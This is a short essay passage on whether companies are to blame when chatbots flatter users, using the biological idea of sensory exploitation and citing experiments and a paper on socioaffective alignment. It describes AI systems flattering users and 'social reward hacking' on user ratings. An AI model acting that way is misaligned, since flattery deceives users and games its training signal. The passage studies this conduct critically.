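Even where an output is a good example of sensory exploitation, little follows about blame, because the term concerns where a feature came from. Blaming a company requires other premises, such as that users were worse off, that the company knew or should have known, and that it could have built the product differently. Cheng and colleagues' experiments bear on the first premise, and the wide differences between recent models bear on the last.

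*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* suggests that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. A company that trains on ratings without checking what they reward can be negligent even if nobody wanted the system to flatter users. An output that does not fit the biological pattern can also be blameworthy. A swindler who asks a chatbot for one flattering letter and uses it to steal someone's money harms the victim, even though this is not sensory exploitation in the biologist's sense.
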